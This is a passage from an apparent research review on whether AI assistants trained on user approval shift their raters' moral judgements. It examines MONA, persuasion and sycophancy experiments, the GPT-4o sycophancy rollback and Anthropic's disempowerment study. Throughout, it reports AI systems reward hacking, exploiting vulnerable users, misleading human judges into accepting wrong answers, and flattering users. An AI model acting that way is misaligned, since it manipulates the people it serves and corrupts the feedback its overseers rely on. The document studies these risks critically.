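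The researchers tested the method on software development, loan applications and a gridworld, and report that it can reduce multi-step reward hacking. None of these tasks is about a person whose values might change. To train a moral adviser, *MONA* would need an overseer whom the adviser's answers don't persuade or deceive. In the therapy-style conversations of Williams and colleagues, the assistant learned to exploit vulnerable users even though each conversation lasted for a single reply. If those users were also the overseers, *MONA* would amount to the same training that produced this problem.

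The developer also has to keep the optimisation short-sighted in practice. Population-based training made short-horizon learners behave as if they planned ahead. A company could recreate this effect by training many assistants with *MONA* and keeping the ones that retained the most subscribers after six months.

### The rule that the experimenter wrote

A simulated user changes only in the ways her program allows. Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed opposing posts to polarise users, and their recommender learned to show such posts. If they had made these posts moderate users' views instead, the same algorithm would have had no incentive to use them this way. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. These experiments are good evidence about learning algorithms, but they can't show whether real people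 respond in the assumed way, how strongly, or for how long.

The rules have some basis in research. The polarisation rule draws on a study by Christopher Bail and others, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. But an average effect in one study is much weaker than an effect that occurs in every partisan user every time. The recommender learned to rely on the effect because it always occurred in the simulation.

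Using a language model as the user removes some of this scripting, since nobody writes in advance how it will rate each reply. But the experimenter still writes the user's profile and the rating instructions. In most of the settings Williams and colleagues used, copies of one model play both the user and the assistant, which may make it unusually easy for the assistant to learn what the user likes.

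A developer could instead fit the simulated user to records of real behaviour. Carroll and colleagues tested this idea by training a neural network on 7,500 ten-step histories of their original simulated users, then training new recommenders against the network. The network ranked the recommenders correctly, but its predictions were least accurate for the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, which changed the simulated users most. It predicted a combined score of 7.17 for that recommender, whose true score was 3.36, and 15.15 for the penalised one, whose true score was 15.52. The researchers could measure this error only because they had written the original users themselves. A developer working with real people can check predictions of clicks but can't observe the preferences behind them.

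Williams and colleagues cite an experiment with human judges, in which Jiaxin Wen and others found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can teach a model to convince people that wrong answers to factual and programming questions are right. This is evidence that the model misled the judges, since they wanted correct answers throughout.

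## Experiments on people: do conversations with AI change moral judgement?

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, measured people's moral judgements before and after conversations with a chatbot instructed to change those judgements.

### A chatbot told to shift moral ratings

The researchers recruited 53 participants, with an average age of 23, through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short descriptions of questionable conduct, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. After each description, they rated how immoral the act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and rated the same act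 again.

For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act itself. If the participant's first rating was above 5, the chatbot was instructed to lower it by bringing up mitigating factors, such as the person's motives or the pressure of the situation. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot had to raise it by bringing up matters such as foreseeable harm or the duties of a role. At exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. It had to sound neutral and never reveal which way it was steering. For the other four acts, a chatbot using the same ByteDance model talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

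About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again. These are the average immorality ratings.

| Conversation | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion towards leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Persuasion towards strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The figures for strictness cover fewer people because the other 21 had not rated any of the discussed acts below 5. Both kinds of persuasion produced statistically significant changes between the first rating and each later one. Ratings before and after the unrelated chats did not differ significantly.

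Teng and colleagues also write that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but their figures don't support this. No difference between the second and third ratings was significant. The average fell by a further 0.17 after persuasion towards leniency, and by the same amount after the unrelated chats that served as the control. The lenient shift, minus the change in the control ratings, is therefore 0.47 points at both the second and third ratings.

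The reported effect sizes are hard to rely on. Cohen's *d* is usually calculated by dividing the difference between two averages by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the ratings are. For strictness after two weeks, the abstract reports 2.069 and the main text 2.269, but this formula gives only about 0.95 from the paper's own averages and standard deviations. For leniency it gives about 0.6 and 0.7, while the paper reports 0.83 and 1.05. The paper may have used a different formula, but the changes in points are a safer guide. A shift of half a point on a nine-point scale is modest, though notable for a five-minute conversation.

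The sample is also small and young, and was recruited from around one university. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, so a larger study would probably find a smaller effect.

### Why the ratings might have moved anyway

The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but ratings also tend to move that way without a chatbot, through regression to the mean. A rating reflects a person's settled view plus whatever influenced her at that moment. If researchers select the acts she rated high, some of those ratings were high by chance, so her next ratings of the same acts will be lower on average.

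The size of the regression to the mean depends on how reliable the ratings are. The lenient group started about 1.9 points above the control average. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.8, where 1 means no random variation, the expected fall would be a fifth of that distance, or 0.38 points. At a reliability of 0.65, regression alone would produce a fall of 0.67 points, which is the whole two-week change. The overall control average can't rule this out, because it mixes high ratings that drift down with low ratings that drift up.

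Teng and colleagues therefore ran a supplementary analysis that split the control acts into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Neither set's ratings changed significantly over the five-minute unrelated chat. The persuaded ratings did change significantly, and the difference from the matching controls was significant for both leniency (*p* = 0.045) and strictness (*p* = 0.008). This is reasonable evidence that the immediate shift was not regression to the mean.

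The evidence that the shift lasted is weaker. Between the second and third ratings, the control acts rated above 5 fell significantly (*p* = 0.005), while the acts from the lenient conversations stayed about where they were. The paper interprets this as regression in the controls and lasting persuasion in the rest. But it also means that the control ratings were moving towards the persuaded ones. If both sets began at 7.5, the persuaded ratings could fall to 7.0 after the conversation and stay there, while the control ratings stayed at 7.5 at first and then fell to 7.0 over the next two weeks. Both of the paper's comparisons would still give the results it reports, but after two weeks no effect of the conversation would remain. Comparing the first rating with the last in the split groups would show how much of the effect remained, but the supplementary analysis compares only the first with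 the second and the second with the third.

The paper's overall measure, a "persuasion index", has a similar problem. It divides each change by the first rating, but assigns the plus or minus sign differently in the two conditions. A fall from 8 to 6 scores +0.25 after a lenient conversation, because the rating moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, and −0.25 after a chat about pets. Regression to the mean therefore always counts as persuasion in one condition and partly cancels out in the other. The index still differed between conditions after two weeks (0.158 against 0.030, *p* = 0.043), but that difference may include some regression to the mean.

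### Persuasion or further thought

Even the immediate effect may not be persuasion. Someone who discusses a manager's decision for five minutes thinks about it more than someone who discusses dogs. She might also have moderated her rating after talking to a friend with no opinion, or after making notes alone. The same people became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, but this doesn't settle whether they were persuaded. The direction of each change depended on the starting rating, and further thought would produce the same pattern if it makes people less extreme.

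A better design would choose the direction at random for every act, so the chatbot would sometimes urge a person who had answered 7 towards 9. A third kind of conversation, about the same act but with no instruction to persuade, would show how much discussion alone contributes.

The title's claim about "moral values" also goes further than the measurements. Participants rated the same eight acts each time, so the study can't show whether a person who became more lenient towards this manager also became more lenient about nepotism in general. The chatbot was instructed to bring up motives and circumstances, and a participant could have become more approving of an act because of these without changing her moral standard.

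Punishment ratings provide little evidence of a deeper change. The persuasion index for punishment was significantly higher than in the control condition just after the conversations (*p* = 0.026), but not two weeks later (*p* = 0.624). Persuasion towards leniency did not significantly reduce the punishment people wanted at either point, and persuasion towards strictness increased it only at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions concerned immorality, not punishment, and that psychologists regard punishment as a separate response built on earlier judgements.

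They also conclude that participants were unaware of the steering, since the participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This is indirect evidence at best, because a person can notice that somebody is trying to change her mind and still find the conversation pleasant.

### Influence that nobody asked for

Experiments with chatbots instructed to persuade show what a government, an advertiser or a political campaign might achieve with one. The objection from change is that an ordinary assistant, trained to please, might change the people who judge it even if nobody intends it to.

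The early evidence on ordinary assistants comes from *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), which found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice and that the advice influenced people's judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot. The experiment had 767 participants (bidt, *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*). About 80 per cent said that what they had read had not influenced their answers (Scimex, *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*), although their answers tended to agree with it. The findings about ChatGPT itself are now mostly of historical interest, because OpenAI has replaced that model many times. The finding that people are poorly aware of being influenced may hold up better.

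Inconsistent advice is bad for the person who receives it, but it has an odd advantage for a society. If half the users hear that an act is right and half hear that it is wrong, many may change their minds while the average judgement stays the same. A consistent adviser would meet the paper's main requirement, but it would also push everyone in the same direction. How far an assistant shifts a population's moral judgements therefore depends on how much its answers agree across users, as well as on how persuasive each answer is.

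Sycophantic models are consistent in a different way, since they take each user's side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common this is, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, the community had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, 11 leading models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

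They then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two, people imagined being the person at fault in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers made the chatbot sycophantic for some people and not for others, and the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial products do. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

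| Experiment | People | Difference in feeling "in the right" | Difference in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Each figure is a regression estimate of the sycophantic group's average minus the other group's. All the differences were highly significant. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI system made a significant difference to either judgement. People who thought the adviser was more objective reacted more strongly.

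This is far stronger evidence than the Hong Kong experiment, because people were randomly assigned to each kind of reply and the groups were large. When people discussed their own conflicts, the difference in feeling "in the right" was half as large as in the first imagined quarrel, and the difference in willingness to repair was a little over a third as large. People who have lived through a quarrel presumably have firmer views about it than people who have just read about one. Experiments that ask people to judge strangers, such as an unknown manager, may therefore overstate how much a chatbot could change views that matter to people.

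Because everyone in these experiments received some reply, the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Participants also gave their ratings shortly after reading or chatting, so the experiments didn't test whether the effect lasted a week.

They don't show a change in moral standards either. Someone who feels more in the right about a quarrel with her sister may still hold the same view of how sisters should treat each other. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss that person's point of view. The replies may have narrowed what people thought about without changing their moral standards.

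People preferred the replies that had this effect, which is the most important result for approval rewards. In both experiments in the preprint, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. If a developer trained an assistant on those ratings, training would favour answers that left users surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. This could be an influence incentive even if people simply enjoy agreement and the change in users is a side effect.

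The influence can also come through a writing assistant. Teng and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Williams-Ceci and others, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, which found small shifts even among users who had been warned about the bias. If accepting a suggestion changes the writer as well as her readers, that adds a second route of influence to the one in the population model of Tsirtsis and colleagues.

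The chatbots in these studies had different instructions. The Hong Kong chatbot was told to change moral ratings. The sycophantic chatbot was told to agree, and the change in judgement followed. The experimenters who used ChatGPT in 2023 did not tell it to persuade anybody. Only the last two cases bear on whether ordinary training on approval changes the judges, and they tested only brief exposure to one reply or one conversation.

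*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeated conversations with AI can gradually narrow the questions a person asks and raise her confidence without giving her any new information. She may then pass her new certainty on to relatives who never use a chatbot. The paper calls this change "drift", but defines it as taking people to a state they would not typically have reached by themselves, so it is induced shift rather than norm drift. The paper is a framework for research and contains no data, so these are hypotheses for a long-term study to test.

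### How long influence lasts

Shifts in moral judgement accumulate over rounds of retraining if they last, but hardly affect the judges' later ratings if they fade before the next round. Teng and colleagues contrast their two-week result with a 2014 study by Huang, Kendrick and Yu, who found that conformity to other people's opinions lasts no more than three days. Teng's team suggests that AI persuasion may last longer because a chatbot can tailor its arguments to the person.

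The comparison is between two very different experiments, one on conforming to what others think and the other on hearing reasons for five minutes. The Hong Kong study had no human persuader to compare with the chatbot, and the effect of a human's reasons might last just as long. Cheng and colleagues labelled identical replies as human or AI and found no significant difference in their effect on people's judgements. Their result concerns the label, not the quality of the arguments, but it gives no reason to think that people treat a chatbot's moral advice differently from a person's.

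Lasting effects are plausible. Teng and colleagues cite work by Costello and others in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Those beliefs are about facts, so evidence can correct them and give people some reason to keep the corrected view. Given the doubts about the two-week comparison, it is still unclear whether a change in moral judgement would last as long after a conversation that added no facts.

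### Measuring judges with an item that never changes

In all these experiments, researchers ask whether AI changed the people. A developer who collects ratings wants to know whether the system changed. If the ratings go up, the system may have improved or the raters may have become easier to please. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tried to tell these apart by having people rate the same thing twice.

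Sixty-three researchers at Duke University rated ideas for research projects in their own fields, in two rounds typically about three weeks apart. In each round, a researcher rated six ideas generated by a language model and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times. The researchers didn't know that one idea would return, and all the ideas had the same format.

Between the rounds, Zhang and his co-authors used first-round ratings to adjust the system that selected the ideas. It scored a pool of 100 candidates for each participant, and the adjusted version picked the six for the second round. This is a small relative of training on human feedback. The average rating of the selected ideas rose by 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which most developers would report as progress. But the rating of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44. The correction subtracts the second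 change from the first:

corrected gain = (change in ratings of the system's ideas) − (change in ratings of the control item)

The paper applies this separately to each participant, and the average comes to −0.16. The apparent improvement has disappeared.

The method is better than the evidence it produced here. The rise of 0.44 was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.121, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). The interval for the corrected gain ran from −0.77 to 0.45, so the system may have got worse, stayed the same or improved by more than the uncorrected figure suggested. In a separate group of 24 people who rated the same seven ideas in both rounds, the average rose by only 0.13, which was not significant either. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that repeating the survey doesn't raise ratings by itself, but it could equally mean that the researchers' standards hardly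 moved.

Individual ratings in the study were noisy. The agreement between a person's two ratings of the same idea was 0.59 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. A person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that her opinion had changed. The length of the gap between rounds didn't predict the change in ratings, though it might have if standards were steadily drifting.

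More control items would help. The paper estimates the noise in one rating at 1.59 points, so the difference between two ratings has a standard error of about 2.2 for one person and 0.28 for the average of 63 people. With five control items each and independent errors, the standard error for 63 people would fall to about 0.13, and a change of 0.44 would be easy to distinguish from noise. The researchers used only one control item because the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes.

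For a moral assistant, the control item could be a fixed answer to a fixed question. Every few months, the developer could take an identical reply to the mother who wants to read her son's messages and mix it into the answers that judges rate. If approval of that reply rose from 60 to 65 per cent while approval of the assistant's new answers rose from 60 to 67 per cent, only 2 of the 7 points would count as improvement.

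This calculation assumes that the change in the judges affects all answers equally. That holds for a judge who has become more generous in general, but not for one whose views on privacy have changed while her views on lying have not, so a developer would need control items on many moral questions. The study's data fit a change in generosity better than a change in criteria, since the weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. A change in generosity affects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but largely cancels out in comparisons. If a judge adds half a point to every answer, she still prefers the same answer in any pair, so a reward model trained on comparisons learns the same thing as before.

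A developer would also need to keep the same control items for years to detect drift at the speeds found in surveys. A norm that moves by one and a half percentage points a year moves by about a tenth of a point in three weeks, so repeating an item after three weeks mostly measures mood, memory and familiarity with the form.

The main limitation of a repeated item is that it shows that judges have changed but not why. A researcher might rate a good published idea more highly after reading a series of weak machine-generated ones, which would be an induced shift. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such adaptation. To separate an induced shift from norm drift, a developer would have to give the same control items to people who never see the system's output and use their ratings as the inaction baseline.

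### Training the raters

Developers can also deliberately change the people who judge their systems. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a way to get better data.

To learn a reward function from people's choices, an algorithm has to assume how rewards turn into choices. The usual assumption, called partial return, is that people add up the rewards within each of two short stretches of behaviour and tend to choose the higher total:

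P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(total of A − total of B))

If A's total is 2 points higher, people should choose it 88 per cent of the time. Under a rival assumption, called regret, people prefer the stretch that contains fewer bad decisions. Suppose one person buys a lottery ticket and wins, and another sensibly doesn't buy one. People who judge by partial return would prefer the winner's stretch, while people who judge by regret would prefer that of the one who kept her money. If people judge in one way and the algorithm is designed for the other, it will infer the wrong reward function from accurate answers.

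Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people fit the assumption, rather than look for the assumption that fits people best, as others have. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. After one of three interventions, participants compared pairs of routes.

The first was to display each route's total reward (its partial return) or its regret next to it. This moved people's choices significantly towards whichever figure they saw, but it isn't practical, because a developer who already knew the rewards wouldn't need to ask people. Teaching people to calculate one of the two figures also worked, with ten participants per group. When other participants learned the method in one game and used it in another, the training carried over for partial return but not for regret, which is harder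 to calculate and seems to have tired them out. Finally, changing only the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect in the same game.

In most cases, the algorithm also learned a better reward function from the altered choices. But when people were trained in partial return within a single game, the learned reward functions did comparatively poorly, even though people had followed the method closely.

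The paper says that its interventions change how people express their preferences but not the underlying reward function. In the game this is true by design, because the researchers taught everyone what each coin and move was worth, so participants had no views of their own about those values for the training to alter. A moral judge has her own views, and if she spends weeks answering "Which reply reflects better reasoning?" when she would naturally have asked which was kinder, she may start to think about her own dilemmas the same way. To test the claim for moral judgement, researchers would need to ask trained and untrained judges the same moral questions, outside the rating task, before and after the training.

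The claim also depends on what counts as the reward function. If it is whatever a method would infer from a person's answers, as in a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), then training that changes those answers can also change the reward function, even when the person's deeper values stay the same.

Judges can give answers that differ from their own views, even without any training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and others, who found that people often adjust their answers when they believe they are teaching an AI system, and sometimes override their own judgement to instil a norm they want it to have. In that case, an approval reward records what judges want the assistant to say, which may be stricter or more lenient than what they would say themselves.

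### The experiment these studies leave undone

None of these studies trained a system on real judges' approval and then compared the change in those judges' moral standards with the change in a control group. The chatbots in Hong Kong and in the sycophancy experiments followed fixed instructions, and nobody retrained them on participants' reactions. The Duke researchers did rate a system that had been adjusted to their ratings, but they were judging science, and all of them saw the system's output, so there was no control group.

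Such an experiment would need at least three groups of volunteers, assigned at random and followed for perhaps six months. The first group would use an assistant that the developer retrains every two weeks on that group's ratings. The second would use the same assistant without retraining. The third would have no assistant for moral questions. Any change in the third group would be norm drift. The difference between the second and third groups would show the effect of using the assistant, and the difference between the first and second would show the added effect of training on approval.

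Researchers would have to supply the moral questions and keep the answers out of the training data. Some questions should be about issues that people had discussed with the assistant, and others about issues they hadn't, to show whether a changed verdict spreads to other cases. The researchers would also have to keep questioning people who stop using the assistant.

If opinion is evenly divided, an experiment needs about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between them. Asking the same people before and after could halve that number if their answers are fairly stable. Detecting a difference of one and a half points, as much as the fastest-changing norms move in a year over the long run, would take more than 17,000 people in each group if each person were asked only once. A company with millions of users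 could recruit that many, but it would have to tell them that the experiment might change their moral views, and the warning might make them more careful.

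## Deployed systems: what has been observed

The loop in the objection from change has three links: a system changes its judges, the changed judges give different feedback, and that feedback changes the system. Any of these can happen without the others. When a company redesigns a product after complaints, feedback has changed the system, but the customers' preferences may not have changed. A newspaper can change its readers' politics without its editors ever finding out. To show that the loop occurs outside the laboratory, researchers need evidence of all three links in the same people and the same system.

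### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, its standing instructions, to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

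OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 points lower than a frank one, while users' ratings score it 0.5 points higher. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the flattering reply scores 0.14 points lower overall and training discourages it. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60 per cent and both sets of scores stay the same, the flattering reply scores 0.02 points higher overall and training favours it.

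User approval, which had helped shape the model, also affected the decision to launch it. Before a release, OpenAI runs A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations generally looked good, though none of those required for launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions.

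This is good evidence that feedback changed a deployed system, although OpenAI calls its assessment early and says only that each change "may have played a part". It published no test that removed only the ratings signal. The case provides no evidence that the system changed the people who judged it. The ratings used in training came from before the release, and most users had the flattering version for only a few days. Cheng and colleagues' experiments make it plausible that flattery made some users surer of themselves, but nobody measured this. The simplest explanation is that people already liked agreement and the new signal gave that preference more weight.

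Some of the people judging GPT-4o objected to its flattery. One user called it manipulation in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. OpenAI says user feedback was among the signals it was monitoring when it decided to act, so feedback probably helped to expose the fault as well as cause it.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of. But if a user reports her satisfaction after six months, the assistant could have changed what satisfies her in that time. Carroll and colleagues showed that optimizing over a longer horizon can make it worthwhile to change a person when the benefits come later. To know whether the new measure is safer, OpenAI would have to check whether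 satisfied users still judge answers as they did at the start.

### Attachment to a model

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Some users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and OpenAI made it available again to paying subscribers. This may be an example of the whole loop, in which a system changes its users and their judgments then influence its developer's decisions.

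Growing fond of a model changes a person's reward function in a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), but it need not change their moral norms. Whether attachment counts as a change in the judges therefore depends on which of these one means by their standards. Suppose the mother who asked about her son's messages had used GPT-4o for a year and found its successor cold. She may only miss a familiar manner that she would have enjoyed from the start. Her moral norms have changed only if she now judges other things differently, for instance if she has come to think that a good friend never criticises.

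OpenAI could partly test whether using GPT-4o changed users' tastes by asking attached users to rate replies from it and the newer model without labels. Their preference for GPT-4o would disappear if it were loyalty to the name. If it persisted, they would like the older style, but showing that using the model gave them that taste would require ratings from before they used it. Protesters are also self-selected, and probably include many who liked GPT-4o most from the beginning.

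Strong attachment is uncommon in ordinary use but not negligible. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, reports signs of severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 Claude conversations. For example, a user might say that she doesn't know who she is without the assistant. The figure comes from a larger study that also looked for changes in people's values.

### Moral verdicts in Claude conversations

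Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They asked whether the assistant might be leading people to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not authentically their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values. They call these outcomes forms of disempowerment.

The researchers could seldom tell a user's own values from a transcript, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each outcome. For value judgements, they looked for users handing moral questions over to the assistant. A case is mild if the user occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion but keeps the final say, and moderate if she regularly asks it to decide right and wrong, for instance whether she is a good person. It is severe if she relies on it systematically, for instance telling it that she trusts only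 its ethical guidance. The mother's single question would probably count as mild at most.

To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant ones, such as most coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on the four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, the first step kept almost 90 per cent of the relevant conversations, and over 95 per cent of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level for all but the severe cases.

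Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 70 conversations has mild potential to distort value judgements, 1 in 210 has moderate potential and 1 in 2,100 has severe potential. Sharma and colleagues found that all forms of potential disempowerment were concentrated in conversations on personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development.

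Claude summarised the 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar summaries. The most common pattern was a verdict on somebody's character, such as calling a partner toxic or manipulative. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. Anthropic stresses that users handed over their judgement voluntarily, but a verdict can still change the person who asked for it.

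Sharma and colleagues then looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (roughly 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent (roughly 270), but no cases of distorted value judgements. They warn that this does not prove such cases were absent, because the method depends on a user recognising the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation. This limitation is especially serious for the objection from change. A person whose standards have fully shifted has nothing to regret by her new standards, so the method would miss the clearest cases of induced shift.

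### How users rated those conversations

To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had pressed thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the share of thumbs up in each group of conversations with the share in the whole sample.

| What might be distorted | Rating where the potential was moderate or severe | Rating where there were signs that it had happened |
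|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Anthropic describes this as a gap between how people see such conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. But the two columns of ratings cover different sets of conversations, and nobody rated the same conversation twice. Sharma and colleagues say the ratings in the second column are low because signs of distorted values and actions often include expressions of regret. A user who writes that she should have trusted her intuition is unlikely to give a thumbs up. The table therefore shows that people who express regret give poor ratings, but not how often people who were happy with a conversation at first come to regret it.

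The high ratings for potential distortion are a problem for any developer who trains on them, because they reward an assistant for handing down moral verdicts. But they don't show that the verdicts changed the people who gave the ratings. Someone who wants to hear that her partner is in the wrong may be pleased when the assistant agrees, as she would have been before she used it. The cases where users adopted false beliefs and still rated the conversation highly come closer to showing that an assistant changed its users and got good ratings from them, but the researchers had no comparison group and no earlier ratings from the same users.

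Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would pass users' preference for disempowering replies on to the assistant. They wrote 360 artificial prompts, such as requests for a moral verdict, to invite disempowering replies, and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used best-of-*N* sampling, which keeps the one of *N* replies that a preference model (also called a reward model) scores highest. A larger *N* imitates stronger training against that model. With a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, the rate of disempowering replies did not change substantially as *N* increased.

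This result suggests that a developer can keep some of the bias in users' ratings out of the system, at least with this preference model and these artificial prompts. It fits OpenAI's account, in which problems began after the company added raw ratings as a separate signal. But a preference model that is neutral about moral verdicts does not correct an assistant that already gives too many.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A feedback loop could produce this trend, but so could a change in who rates conversations. For instance, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, users have less reason to complain about them, so emotional conversations could make up a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

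They also analysed each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person from one month to the next. Anthropic has since run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage with the same tool. An outside team could add independent scrutiny, but it would need records that link each person's conversations over time to detect whether the people who judge AI systems had changed.

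### Social media feeds

Experiments on social media feeds provide better evidence about cause and effect. Researchers can randomly assign users to different feeds, and the control group serves as the inaction baseline that chat records lack. The experiments measure political attitudes, which overlap with moral norms but are not the same. The feeds resemble an assistant trained on approval, since platforms rank posts partly by how users reacted to earlier ones.

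The largest collaboration with a platform found no significant effect on attitudes. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with newest-first feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly over three months.

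Related experiments changed the content more directly. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied posts from sources that share a user's politics. Showing people fewer of these posts did not change their attitudes, and neither did removing reshared posts, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

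These experiments removed something that people had already been using, perhaps for years. If a feed has a lasting influence, removing it may change nothing even though introducing it did. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both introducing and removing the ranked feed on X, formerly Twitter. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 3,759 of them had been on the ranked feed and 1,206 on the chronological feed.

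Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. These are the results for users who began on the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

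Across all the questions on policy and current events, the average shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change. For users who began on the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the contrast to the accounts that people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those activists and so kept seeing their posts even in a chronological feed. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the two groups of users differed from the start. Users had to choose the chronological feed deliberately, and those who did may react differently to new content. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the contrast,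 but unmeasured traits could still contribute.

The X experiment shows that people who stop using a system can still differ from people who never used it. So if a developer withdraws an assistant from some users for three months and finds no change in their moral views, that doesn't show that the assistant never influenced them.

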